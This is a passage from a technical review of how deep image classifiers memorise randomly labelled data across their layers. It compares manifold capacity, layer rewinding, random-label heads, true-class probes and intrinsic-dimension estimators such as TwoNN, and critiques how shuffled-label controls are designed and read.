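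For ball-shaped manifolds, the theory gives capacity as an integral. When R√D is above about 2, it simplifies to

capacity ≈ (1 + R²) / (1 + R²D).

Capacity is about 0.10 for classes with a radius of 1 and a dimension of 20. Halving only the dimension raises it to 0.18, and halving only the radius raises it to 0.21, so smaller or lower-dimensional classes are easier to separate. Capacity also falls when the class centres lie in similar directions, which Stephenson and colleagues measured separately as centre correlation.

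### Before and after memorisation

The network was analysed at the epoch with the best test accuracy and again at the end of training, with ten random seeds. The table summarises how capacity changed across the layers of VGG-16.

| Examples | Best epoch | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Unpermuted | Rises in the deeper layers | Much the same |
| Permuted | Near the floor of 0.04 throughout | Near the floor until the last few layers, then rises sharply |
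| Restored | Rises in the deeper layers | Rises at first, but in the last layers is lower than at the best epoch |
| Test | No significant difference from restored | Similar to restored |

At the best epoch, the network grouped restored images by their true classes and classified many of them correctly, although it had been trained to give them other labels. Features learned from the clean half of the data evidently carried over to the rest.

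By the final epoch, the network had learned the random labels. From the twelfth of the 13 convolutional layers onwards, the capacity of the permuted manifolds rose, their radius and dimension fell, and the true classes of the randomly labelled images became harder to separate again. The early layers had hardly changed since the best epoch and still grouped images by true class.

Similarly, the permuted manifolds in ResNet-18 stayed at the floor until the last two layers. In AlexNet, an older and smaller convolutional network, the change began in the last three layers and was weaker. But a fully connected network trained on synthetic spheres started to separate its permuted manifolds after the second of its five hidden layers. The finding that the change occurs in the last few layers may therefore hold better for these convolutional networks than for networks in general.

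In the appendix, Stephenson and colleagues also vary the share of permuted labels from none to all, and report capacity at the first convolutional layer, a middle layer and the final layer of the three CIFAR-100 networks. Across the range, capacity for permuted manifolds stayed near the floor at the first two depths, and in VGG-16 and ResNet-18 these manifolds became separable by the final layer. This suggests that memorisation appears late at other shares of random labels, not only when half are random. Three depths are too few to show whether the change is as abrupt when every label is random, and the paper doesn't discuss that case separately.

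The training runs used a low learning rate of 0.0001 and large batches of 1,024 images because ordinary settings may not work well when many labels are random. A fully random control may need the same adjustment, and the run on real labels would then have to use it too.

Network width also affects the geometry. Stephenson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 at different widths with 10% label noise. As width increased, the manifold dimension of test images at the final epoch fell, rose and fell again, while radius and centre correlation each changed in only one direction. If two memorising networks differ in manifold dimension, the cause could therefore be a difference in width.

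### Rewinding one layer at a time

If memorisation depends on the late layers, undoing their training should restore some of the lost test accuracy. Stephenson and colleagues trained VGG-16 for 1,000 epochs, then rewound one layer's weights to their values at an earlier epoch. Rewinding the last convolutional layer, but not the three fully connected layers above it, brought test accuracy to more than 90% of that of the best early-stopped network.

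Rewinding an early layer to its weights from earlier in training lowered test accuracy, and the further back it went, the more accuracy fell. In ResNet-18, by contrast, rewinding the last layer gave the highest test accuracy when it went all the way back to its random initial weights, so what that layer had learned by the end of training was apparently reducing accuracy on new images.

Rewinding a layer gives stronger evidence than the geometry alone because it tests the effect of changing the network. But it shows only that memorisation depends on the late layer, which may not store everything the network memorised. Rewinding an early layer is also more disruptive, because it changes the input to every layer above it, and those layers have adapted to its final weights. Test accuracy could fall because of this mismatch even if the early layer had taken part in memorisation.

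The geometry of the activations stabilised in early layers before late ones, but the rewinding experiment suggests that the early layers' weights took longer than the late layers' to reach their final state. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the order in which layers learn, depending on whether they tracked weights or activations.

### Why the network ignores random labels at first

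Stephenson and colleagues found that gradients in early layers did not become small until well after memorisation, so weak training signals do not explain why these layers avoid memorising. They propose an explanation based on how much images with the same label have in common.

Consider the output-layer weight that connects a feature φ to a class. The labels push this weight up in proportion to the average of

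y(x) × (φ(x) − φ̄),

where y(x) is 1 if image x has that class as its label and 0 otherwise, and φ̄ is the feature's average over all images. The weight grows if the feature tends to be above average in images with that label. The rest of the gradient depends on the network's own predictions. It is close to zero at the start, when the network gives all classes about the same probability.

Many images that share a true label can push the weight in the same direction, whereas the contributions of images that share a random label mostly cancel. With 25,000 permuted images in 100 classes, each label has about 250 images. If the feature has a standard deviation of 1, its average over 250 unrelated images will typically differ from φ̄ by about 1/√250, or 0.06. If images of the true class are on average 0.5 above φ̄, an equally large group of clean images would contribute about eight times as much.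 More data weakens the random part further, because chance differences shrink as the groups grow.

The measured gradients broadly fit this account. Early in training, the label-dependent part of the gradient was much larger for unpermuted examples than for permuted ones, except in the last two layers of AlexNet, where permuted examples contributed heavily from early on. A similar but weaker effect appeared in the later layers of ResNet-18 when it was trained on Tiny ImageNet.

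The argument better explains why memorisation comes late in training than why it appears in the later layers. It applies near the initial weights, where a deep network behaves almost linearly, and it predicts a small signal from random labels in every layer. Stephenson and colleagues list the abrupt change with depth among the findings that need more investigation. The argument also relies on comparing random labels with true ones in the same dataset. In a fully random control, no true labels dominate the gradient, so the labels provide only small chance correlations at the start of training.

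### Reading random labels at different depths

Becker and colleagues looked for memorisation without corrupting the main network's training labels. They used the extra output layers described earlier, which they call random-label prediction heads, but without the penalty. Each head takes one layer's activations as input, and only the head learns from the random labels.

In one experiment, ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with 12 blocks, was trained on ImageNet with 100,000 random labels, so about 13 images shared each label. By the end of training, a head on the final features predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. Its accuracy began to rise shortly before the gap between training and test accuracy appeared, at around epoch 20. When heads were attached after each block, accuracy clearly rose with depth, from nearly 0% after the first block to a high level after the later ones.

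The head's large size doesn't explain the memorising by itself, because heads of the same form did poorly after early blocks. Becker and colleagues also froze the network at successive checkpoints and trained a new head on each one, always with the same initial weights and the same random labels. The new head couldn't fit its labels on the untrained network, so training had changed the final features in a way that made individual images easier to pick out.

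One could test the depth trend by training new heads at every depth of the untrained network and of several later checkpoints. The reshuffling check described earlier doesn't test this trend because it concerned the penalty.

The number of random labels a head can fit still depends on its size. On CIFAR-100, a head with 1,024 random labels could fit them on small subsets but not on the full dataset, although a larger head reached 100%. In other experiments, adding a wide hidden layer let the head recover many more labels. Comparisons between layers are fairest when the layers have the same number of features, as the blocks of a vision transformer do. If the layers differ in width, differences in head size alone could create a trend across layers.

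The trend with depth also didn't hold for text. When Becker and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa to sort questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic, accuracy on random labels peaked at layer 7 of 12 and then fell. They suggest that the model may be larger than the dataset requires. They tested only one model and one dataset for text, so it isn't clear whether the difference comes from the architecture, the data or the size of the task.

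### Moving memorisation with a penalty

The penalty experiments show that the depth at which memorisation appears isn't fixed. When Becker and colleagues penalised only the head after the last block of the vision transformer, random-label accuracy fell sharply there and in the two blocks below, but rose in blocks 2 to 6. They suggest that the network had begun to turn image-specific features into class information earlier, where the penalty couldn't detect it. The accuracy of heads trained to predict the true classes also rose in the earlier layers, which supports this explanation.

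Penalising only block 8 drove the accuracy of its head towards zero, but accuracy fell little in the neighbouring blocks and soon recovered in later ones. Blocks 9 to 12 work only from the output of block 8, so that output must still have contained enough information to tell the images apart, in a form that the head couldn't use. Near-zero accuracy at a layer's head therefore doesn't show that the layer has discarded information about individual images.

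The same caution applies to a manifold capacity of 0.04. An early layer at this floor doesn't group images by their random labels, but it may still supply the details that later layers use to group them. Becker and colleagues observed something similar in the first block of their transformer, where activations contain plenty of information about individual images but a head can predict almost none of the random labels from them.

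Penalising all 12 blocks at once suppressed the random-label accuracy after every block, but test accuracy didn't improve. Heads placed inside the last four blocks could still detect some memorisation. Where memorisation seems to be can therefore depend on whether it is measured inside a block or at its output.

Becker and colleagues also compared their measure with two others. When they varied the width of a residual network on CIFAR-100, a head's accuracy correlated strongly (r = 0.93) with how well an entire network of the same width could fit random labels, which makes the heads a plausible shortcut for estimating how much a network could memorise. For individual images, though, the heads' accuracy had almost no correlation (r = 0.08) with a score that measures whether a network needs to train on an image to classify it correctly. A depth profile from the heads may therefore not show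 where a network stores its unusual examples, even if the heads' accuracy reflects its overall capacity to memorise.

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) looked for memorisation down to the level of single neurons. According to Becker and colleagues, it showed that memorisation is localised across layers and even within specific neurons. If so, an average over a whole layer could miss some of the memorisation.

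### True classes inside memorising networks

A network can do badly on new images even though its activations still separate their true classes. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with a probe called the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier (MASC). For each class, the probe uses principal component analysis to find a linear subspace that captures 99% of the variation in that class's training activations at one layer. It assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's activations. The probe uses the same partly random training labels as the network, so it has no extra information about the true classes.

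In every network trained with 20% to 80% of its labels randomised, except ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 20%, the probe beat the network's own test accuracy in at least one layer. A fully connected network trained on MNIST with 80% of its labels randomised classified 34% of test digits correctly, while the probe scored over 80% in the later layers. In many networks, a probe on a late layer also came close to perfect accuracy on the corrupted training labels. The same layer could therefore separate training images by their memorised labels and still contain much information about the true classes of new images.

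Ketha and Ramaswamy also built the subspaces from the true training labels, much as Stephenson and colleagues did with restored examples. Even when all the training labels had been random, the probe reached 95% accuracy on MNIST in the last hidden layer and 69% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, it reached only 4%. CIFAR-100 is harder than the other two datasets, and the drop suggests that the MNIST result is a poor guide to what survives in general.

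This doesn't directly contradict the finding that true classes become tangled in late layers. Stephenson and colleagues measured how easily a flat boundary could separate random groups of whole classes, and that measure fell without necessarily reaching its floor. A probe needs only to put most images closest to the right class. (Ketha and Ramaswamy describe the rewinding result the wrong way round, as if rewinding the early layers had restored test accuracy.)

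### What an untrained network already provides

In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) followed the same kinds of networks through training. They use "latent generalisation" for the accuracy that a probe of a layer can reach on true labels. In most cases, this accuracy rose with the network's test accuracy. After the peak, the network's accuracy dropped steeply, while the probe's accuracy in the best layers usually fell less and levelled off at a higher value.

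Before any training, the networks performed at about chance, but the probe was already well above it. With 80% of labels randomised, the probe did better on the best layer of the untrained network than on the best layer of the trained one for fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet. In these three cases, the probe's lead over the trained network is poor evidence that training built features for the true classes, because random weights preserved more of what the probe needed. The same happened for AlexNet at 60% noise, but at 20% and 40% the probe did better on the trained networks in every case.

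Without this comparison, the depth profile of ResNet-18 could be misleading. Its early layers gave the highest probe accuracy, but they had not necessarily learned the true classes and escaped memorisation. Accuracy at the layer before the first residual block stayed almost flat throughout training. At high noise levels, probes on some early layers of the untrained network even scored higher than the trained network did with early stopping.

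Width may also explain part of this profile. The early layers that Ketha and Ramaswamy analysed in ResNet-18 had 16,384 features, while the final pooling layer had 512. In most of their networks, the probe tended to work best on the layers with the most features. Reducing every layer to the same number of features, for example by random projection, would help separate the effects of depth and width.

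### Different probes, different depths

The choice of probe can also change which layers seem to retain the true classes. MASC is a quadratic classifier. If p₁, p₂, … are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span a class's subspace, the score for activations x is

(x·p₁)² + (x·p₂)² + …

and the class with the highest score wins. Ketha and Ramaswamy compared it with a linear alternative, VeLPIC, which uses a single direction for each class. That direction is the leading principal component of the class's activations, with its sign chosen to point towards the class average.

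The linear probe often did better, especially with many random labels, but the quadratic probe did much better in the early layers of ResNet-18. In some of the smaller convolutional networks, such as the one trained on Fashion-MNIST, the quadratic probe worked well in early layers and poorly in late ones, while the linear probe worked about as well in the late layers. A researcher who used only the quadratic probe might have concluded that the late layers had lost the true classes, even though the linear probe could still recover them.

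A standard logistic regression probe, trained to fit the corrupted labels, often did worse than the other two probes, and in most networks its accuracy declined together with the network's in at least one or two layers. Ketha and Ramaswamy speculate that fitting the corrupted labels lowers accuracy on the true ones. If they are right, memorisation by the probe could explain part of an apparent loss of true-class information in late layers.

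The researchers also used the linear probe to edit the network, replacing the output layer's weights with the class directions from the last hidden layer and setting the biases to zero. This makes the network predict exactly what the probe would. In most cases, the edit immediately raised test accuracy in the later part of training. In the cases shown, accuracy on the corrupted training set generally settled near the share of labels that were still true, as expected if the edit had removed the memorised associations. So in these networks, much of the loss in test accuracy came from how the output layer used the features below it.

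ResNet-18 was again different, in that the edit made it worse at lower noise levels, because none of the probes found more true-class information in its late layers than the network already used. When training continued on the corrupted labels after the edit, test accuracy in many cases declined again over the next 60 epochs, though usually less than it would have without the edit.

### Which conclusions about depth hold up

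The table compares what the methods can tell us about depth.

| Method | What the researchers look for | Result | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold capacity | Images grouped by random label | A sharp rise in the last few layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 | Earlier layers may contribute without grouping the images |
| Rewinding | Recovery of test accuracy after restoring old weights | Late layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 | Rewinding an early layer disrupts all the layers above it |
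| Random-label heads | Random labels that a simple output layer can learn | A rise with depth in the vision transformer, but a peak at layer 7 in RoBERTa | Image-specific information may be there in a form the head can't read |
| Probes for true classes | True-class information left after memorisation | Early or late layers, depending on the network and probe | Layer width, or information already present before training |

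For image classifiers, the best-supported conclusion is that later layers can sort images by arbitrary labels but early layers don't. Results from manifold capacity and random-label heads both support this, though only one of the two methods used corrupted training labels. Rewinding and output-layer editing add evidence that changes near the end of a network can undo much of the harm to test accuracy, although ResNet-18 is a partial exception for editing.

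The exact layer at which memorisation starts is much less certain. In VGG-16, capacity changes abruptly over a few layers, but in the vision transformer accuracy increases with depth, and the text model doesn't follow the same pattern. These studies also differ in architecture, data and the number of images per random label, so the disagreement can't be attributed to the measures alone. Applying the capacity, head and probe measures to the same checkpoints would be the obvious way to test how much the choice of measure matters.

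Late layers can retain information about the true classes after a network has memorised random labels. The classes become harder to separate in the late layers of VGG-16, but a suitable probe can still recover them in other networks. To claim that a particular layer has lost this information, a researcher would need to try more than one kind of probe and compare the results with those from the same layer before training.

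## Checking claims about dimensionality

Stephenson and colleagues found that groups of images with the same random label lose dimension in late layers as a network memorises them. Other studies report higher dimension under random labels. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "dimension" to mean different measurements. The best-known claims about intrinsic dimension (ID) in image classifiers rely on the TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours") estimator.

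### How TwoNN works

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced TwoNN in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. The estimator relies on the fact that volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8, and in d dimensions the factor is 2ᵈ. The calculation has three steps:

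1. For each point in the activation cloud, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest, and compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
2. Assume that the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/m of the centre is the ratio of the two volumes, 1/mᵈ, and this is also the chance that μ exceeds m. Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution. The density has dropped out, so crowded and sparse parts of the cloud can contribute equally.
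3. Choose the d that makes the observed ratios most probable, which is known as maximum likelihood. For N points, the answer is N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N).

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0. Their logarithms add up to about 1.64, so the estimated dimension is 5/1.64, or about 3.05. If the ratios are independent, this formula overestimates the dimension by 25% on average with five ratios and by 0.05% with 2,000. Real ratios are not quite independent, because nearby points share neighbours, but using only non-overlapping groups of points makes little difference in practice.

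Facco and colleagues estimated the dimension d by fitting a line instead of using maximum likelihood. If the chance that a ratio exceeds m is 1/mᵈ, the negative logarithm of that chance is d ln m, so plotting it against ln m should give a straight line with slope d. They left out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few extreme values can tilt the line. On a 20-dimensional dataset with many outliers, leaving them out changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

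TwoNN can estimate the dimension of curved point clouds because it uses only each point's close neighbours. On a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions, it estimated a dimension of 2.01.

### Why high dimensions come out too low

The neighbours are close only if the dimension is low. The table illustrates this with 2,000 points spread evenly through a ball. The second column gives the median ratio that the Pareto law predicts, and the third gives the typical distance from the centre to the nearest point.

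| True dimension | Median ratio r₂/r₁ | Distance to the nearest point, as a share of the ball's radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 2% |
| 20 | 1.035 | 68% |
| 100 | 1.007 | 93% |

In 100 dimensions, even the nearest point is almost at the edge of the ball, so the assumption of constant density has to hold across nearly the whole cloud. The ratios are also so close to 1 that a small error in them greatly changes the estimate.

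In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) describe TwoNN estimates as very close to the true intrinsic dimension when it is below about 20 and moderately too low above that. They advise treating estimates above 20 as lower bounds. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, also found underestimates on synthetic data of known dimension. Facco and colleagues had described overestimates on Gaussian clouds and hard-edged cubes, so the estimator is worth testing on data that resemble the point cloud being measured.

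The estimate also depends on the number of points. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points from a flat two-dimensional sheet and added faint noise in 20 other directions. On subsets of about 1,000 points, TwoNN gave a dimension of 2. With more points, the nearest neighbours were closer together, so the noise made up more of the distance between them and the estimate rose. Neither answer is wrong, because the noise adds noticeable dimensions only at small scales. The usual check is to repeat the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets and look for a range of subset sizes where it stays constant.

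*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extended the TwoNN method. One of the paper's estimators, Gride, can also use more distant neighbours, such as the second and fourth. It is less sensitive to noise than TwoNN and shows how the estimate changes with scale.

### The rise and fall across layers

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using 500 images from each of seven categories. They estimated the intrinsic dimension (ID) for each category separately and averaged the results. In most of the networks, the ID rose in the early layers and then fell steadily towards the output. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked between 100 and 120, about 20% to 40% of the way through the network. The heights of these peaks are not reliable, because TwoNN is inaccurate for IDs this far above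 20.

For the last hidden layer, they pooled about 2,000 training images from all categories. The ID ranged from about 12 to 25 across the 14 networks, and its correlation with the error on test images was 0.94. Networks with a lower ID made fewer errors. (The error here is the share of images whose true class is not among the network's five best guesses.)

This correlation is across different architectures. When Ansuini and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from 50 different sets of initial weights, the correlation between last-layer intrinsic dimension and accuracy was −0.003. They suggest that accuracy varied too little between the runs to show a relationship. Even so, a control run is meant to test whether intrinsic dimension tracks generalisation across training runs of a single network, and a strong correlation across architectures is poor evidence that it does.

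An untrained VGG-16 had a nearly flat intrinsic dimension (ID) profile across its layers, so the architecture and the images don't by themselves produce the rise and fall seen in the trained network. A linear measure, the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance, had a profile of much the same shape before and after training. In the last hidden layer of the trained network, this measure was about 200, while the TwoNN estimate of ID was about 18.

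To find the source of that gap, Ansuini and colleagues generated a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the real one. Its TwoNN estimate was far higher than 18 and kept growing with the number of points. The low ID of the real cloud therefore depends on something the covariance doesn't capture, such as curvature or clustering.

### What one small control can support

Ansuini and colleagues ran their shuffled-label control on MNIST, using a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, which reached zero training error. The intrinsic dimension (ID) grew considerably through the second half of the network and came close to ten in the output layer, the maximum possible with ten units. In the same architecture trained on true labels, the ID fell from layer to layer.

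They conclude that the fall in ID across the last layers reflects learning from data that allow generalisation. They also suggest that a substantial rise in ID in those layers is enough to identify a network trained on inconsistent labels, without measuring its test performance.

The control network fit its labels without reducing the intrinsic dimension (ID) in its last layers, which is enough to refute the claim that every network that fits its labels must do so. But a single control gives much weaker support to the opposite generalisation, that memorising networks raise the ID and can be recognised by it.

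One problem is that the two runs differed in more than their labels. The real run lasted 200 epochs with a learning rate of 0.0004 and no momentum. The control lasted 500 epochs with a learning rate of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9. Momentum at that level carries most of each update into the next and makes the long-run step about ten times larger. The control therefore had 12.5 times the effective learning rate for 2.5 times as many epochs, which gave its weights roughly 30 times as much room to move.

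The control also can't test the initial rise in intrinsic dimension (ID), because this small network showed none with true labels either. The error bars come from repeatedly drawing 90% of the same 2,000 images, so they don't show how much the ID would vary between training runs. With one run of each kind, a rank test can't give a one-sided p-value below 0.5.

The choice of images may matter most. Ansuini and colleagues used test images for the real run, and presumably for the control too. A network trained on true labels should place a new picture of a seven near the other sevens, but one trained on shuffled labels has no particular group to put it in. Attri and Guth's memorising networks disagreed about new images even though they agreed on the training set. The growth in ID might therefore reflect how a memorising network spreads out new images, rather than how it arranges the ones it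 has memorised. Measuring ID on the training images as well, for both the real run and the control, would settle this.

One NeurIPS (2019) reviewer of *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* questioned whether nearest neighbours are well defined in layers with so many units, where a few "hub" points can be neighbours of many others. Ansuini and colleagues report that accuracy didn't drop noticeably when they embedded artificial data in 100,000 dimensions, and they argue that thinning out the data would remove the influence of hubs. These tests address the number of units, but they don't remove the bias at high intrinsic dimension. Another reviewer saw limited novelty in the shuffled-label result because an earlier paper had already studied intrinsic dimension with noisy labels.

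### Compression and expansion during training

That paper, *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2018), tracked the ID of one layer over time. It used a local version, which estimates the dimension at each point from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the distance takes in eight times as many neighbours, the local dimension is 3, because 2³ = 8.

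They trained a 12-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 5-layer one on MNIST, either with true labels or with 40% of the labels replaced by wrong ones. They measured the second-to-last layer on 1,280 test points, in ten batches of 128, and looked for each point's neighbours within its batch.

With true labels, the average local intrinsic dimensionality fell during training and levelled off as test accuracy stabilised. With noisy labels, it fell less far and then rose, while test accuracy rose and then fell. Ma and colleagues saw similar trends in two other networks and datasets. They call the two stages dimensionality compression and expansion, and they use the turning point as a signal to change the training loss before the network fits the wrong labels.

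This timing agrees with Arpit and colleagues' finding that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. In Ma and colleagues' explanation of the expansion, training gradually moves a mislabelled image towards the images that share its wrong label, but the image still has features of its true class. It is therefore an outlier among its new neighbours, and the cloud of points around it has to extend in more directions to include it.

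The explanation is plausible, but it concerns mislabelled training images, while the curves are averages over test points. For it to hold, the distortion would have to spread from the memorised images to the space around the test points. Another possible explanation is the small batch size. In a batch of 128 images from ten classes, each image has only about 12 others from its own class. A neighbourhood larger than that includes images from other classes, so the estimate could rise because the classes have moved closer together.

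A late rise in ID is also not specific to memorisation. Ansuini and colleagues tracked a VGG-16 network as it trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels, and found that the ID of its last hidden layer dropped and then slowly rose, without substantial overfitting. They conclude that whether ID signals overfitting may depend on the architecture and the data.

In the noisy runs, 60% of the images in each class kept their true label and fewer than 5% received any particular wrong one, so these runs were only partly random controls. The early compression may simply reflect the true classes. Tracking the intrinsic dimension of a fully random run at successive checkpoints would show whether the compression still happens when the labels carry no information about those classes.

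### Dimension of input regions

In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) found that random labels lower dimension, but they measured the dimension of class regions in the space of possible images. The class region for "cat" contains every combination of pixel values that the network labels as a cat with more than a chosen probability, usually 50%.

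One method estimates the dimension of a region by searching random flat slices of the input space. In three dimensions, a random line will usually miss another line but hit a plane. More generally, two flat sets in a space of D dimensions will usually meet only if their dimensions add up to at least D. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so if the search needs a 50-dimensional slice to reach the "cat" region, that region has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − 50 = 3,022.

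In a ResNet20 trained on true CIFAR-10 labels, every class region had more than 3,000 dimensions. The images themselves have far fewer, since about 98 principal components explain 90% of the variance within a class. When the network was trained to 100% accuracy on shuffled labels, its class regions had significantly lower dimension.

Fort and colleagues see this as consistent with a close link between high-dimensional regions and good generalisation. Larger training sets and wider networks also produced higher-dimensional regions. But averaging the predictions of several networks reduced the dimension while improving performance, so a low value alone doesn't imply memorisation. The dimension also dipped partway through training before rising again. If a control is still near this dip when it reaches 100% training accuracy, part of its difference from the real run could come from timing.

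### Rank and alignment of the weights

The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found higher rank under random labels, but this is the rank of the weights, not of activations or input regions.

Effective rank depends on a matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, which give the strength of the matrix along each of its main directions. Dividing each one by their total gives shares p₁, p₂, …, and the thesis defines effective rank as their entropy,

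effective rank = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Four equal singular values, each divided by their sum, have an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. Values of 97, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of about 0.17. Raising e to the power of each entropy gives the effective number of directions, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

The thesis divides the entropy by the matrix's ordinary rank to compare layers, but this doesn't put layers of different sizes on the same scale. If all the singular values are equal, the result is about 0.046 for rank 100 and 0.015 for rank 400. Comparing the same layer in the real run and the control avoids the problem.

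A layer can have high-rank weights and still produce low-dimensional activations. A 400 × 400 identity matrix has the highest effective rank possible for its size, but if its inputs lie on a two-dimensional sheet, its outputs will too. Training on random labels could therefore raise the rank of a layer's weights while bringing the activations for images in each random class closer together.

Alignment measures how closely the strongest output directions of one layer match the strongest input directions of the next. Each singular value has an input direction and an output direction. The thesis pairs these directions by rank, strongest with strongest, computes the absolute value of each pair's inner product, and averages the first ten. A score of 1 would mean that each layer sends its strongest signals along the directions to which the next layer responds most. Unrelated directions in a layer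 of 400 units would score about 0.04 by chance.

The contrast described earlier, with alignment lasting only under true labels, was clearest in the multilayer perceptron and weaker in VGG and the LSTM. Lasting alignment may therefore be a sign of learning from true labels, but it does not measure dimension and needs to be compared with controls separately.

### Why the results point in different directions

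The table shows how the studies differ in what they measure, which points they use, which labels the network learned and how far training had gone.

| Study | Quantity | Points | Random labels | Stage of training | Result under random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | ID of activations | Test images, all classes together | All | After zero training error | Rises through the later layers |
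| Ma and colleagues | Local ID of activations | Test points, all classes together | 40%, all of them wrong | Throughout | Falls, then rises |
| Stephenson and colleagues | Manifold dimension of activations | Training images, one random class at a time | Half | Best epoch and final epoch | Falls in late layers |
| Fort and colleagues | Dimension of class regions | All possible inputs, one class at a time | All | At 100% training accuracy | Lower than with true labels |
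| *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* | Effective rank of weights | None | All | Throughout | Higher than with true labels |

All five results could be true of one network that has just finished memorising random labels for CIFAR-10. In its late layers, training images that share a random label would have moved close together, so each group would have a low dimension. New images would not belong to these groups and would be more spread out, so their ID would be high. The weights would have to separate images that look alike, which may take more directions. Because similar images would often have different labels, the network may make confident predictions only in small, broken-up regions of input space. This account is untested, since the measurements come from different networks.

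Different measures of dimensionality can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network and images. If training continues long enough after a perfect fit, the last hidden layer's representations of the training images in each class may shrink towards a single point (neural collapse). With ten classes, the resulting ten points span at most nine dimensions, so the participation ratio of the training images can't exceed 9 after full collapse, whether the labels are true or random. It is exactly 9 if the classes are equally large and evenly spaced. A low participation ratio at that stage therefore doesn't distinguish learning from memorisation.

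TwoNN and the participation ratio could give very different results just before the collapse is complete. Suppose each class is a tiny ball that extends equally in 50 directions. The two nearest neighbours of almost every image belong to its own class, and the ratio of their distances doesn't depend on the size of the ball. TwoNN would therefore estimate the dimension inside each ball, probably giving a number below 50, while the participation ratio would stay close to 9. If the images in each class collapse to a single point, the nearest-neighbour distance r₁ is zero and the ratio is undefined.

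The stage of training therefore matters even among checkpoints with perfect accuracy. A control that has just fitted its labels may have a high dimension that later falls as its classes collapse. If the real run reached perfect accuracy much earlier, its classes may already have collapsed, and the difference in dimension would partly reflect its longer training after that point.

### Can a control rescue a biased estimator?

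In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (April 2026), Schulte and Rügamer argue that the usual estimates of intrinsic dimension (ID) don't track the true ID of a network's activations. Their experiments on data of known dimension show that TwoNN and a related estimator underestimate the ID drastically more as the true ID increases. They also prove that the estimated pattern of ID across layers can't be right, so the error isn't just a constant bias.

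The proof applies to layers that are Lipschitz functions, which means there is a fixed limit on how much they can stretch distances. For example, a layer might never make two points more than ten times as far apart. Most standard layers meet this condition, including linear and convolutional layers, ReLUs and pooling. A Lipschitz function can bend, fold or flatten a sheet, but it can't turn it into a solid, so the true ID can't increase from one layer to the next. Yet in almost every study that Schulte and Rügamer discuss, including the one by Ansuini and colleagues, the estimated ID increases in early layers. The same happens when the images come from a single class.

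An experiment by Ansuini and colleagues supports this criticism, although they ran it for another purpose. They changed the brightness of each MNIST image by a random amount, and the estimated ID of the images fell from about 13 to about 3. Adding an independent source of variation can't reduce the number of coordinates needed to describe the images, but it stretched the cloud of images a long way in one direction, which evidently lowered the TwoNN estimate.

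Schulte and Rügamer propose that intrinsic dimension (ID) estimates mainly reflect how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. Across the layers of several language and vision models, ID estimates rose and fell much as an entropy measure of this spread did. Hadfield's work, which approximates the distribution of distances between points in a Gaussian cloud, points to a possible reason. For a cloud with equal variance in every direction to have the same mean and variance of squared distances, its number of directions must exactly equal the original cloud's participation ratio.

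Ansuini and colleagues made an artificial Gaussian cloud for VGG-16 with the same covariance as the real one, but its TwoNN estimate was much higher, so the spread of variance can't be the whole explanation. An ID estimate can therefore add information to a linear measure, even if it isn't the true ID.

A matched control has the same architecture as the network under study, and the researcher measures the same layer in both with the same images. Any bias that depends only on the number of points or units is then the same for both networks. The control can't remove bias that depends on the shape of the point cloud, which may differ between them. The theorem limits changes from layer to layer within one network, so it doesn't rule out a difference between the two.

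The flat sheet described earlier, with faint noise in 20 other directions, strictly has 22 dimensions, although TwoNN gives 2 at the right scale. If the real run produced this cloud and the control produced one with much stronger noise, the estimate for the control would be far higher, even though both clouds have 22 dimensions. The comparison would show that the labels changed the geometry, but not that the control needed more coordinates.

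This weaker conclusion is often enough for questions about memorisation. The strict dimension also has little practical meaning for a language model. Schulte and Rügamer point out that the model's vocabulary is finite, so text of limited length can produce only a finite set of activations, and a finite set of points has dimension zero.

The MNIST control can be read in the same way. The growth in estimated ID from layer to layer can't be a growth in true dimension. But the estimates in the later layers were higher with shuffled labels than with true ones, and that difference between the two networks is real, though their training settings also differed.

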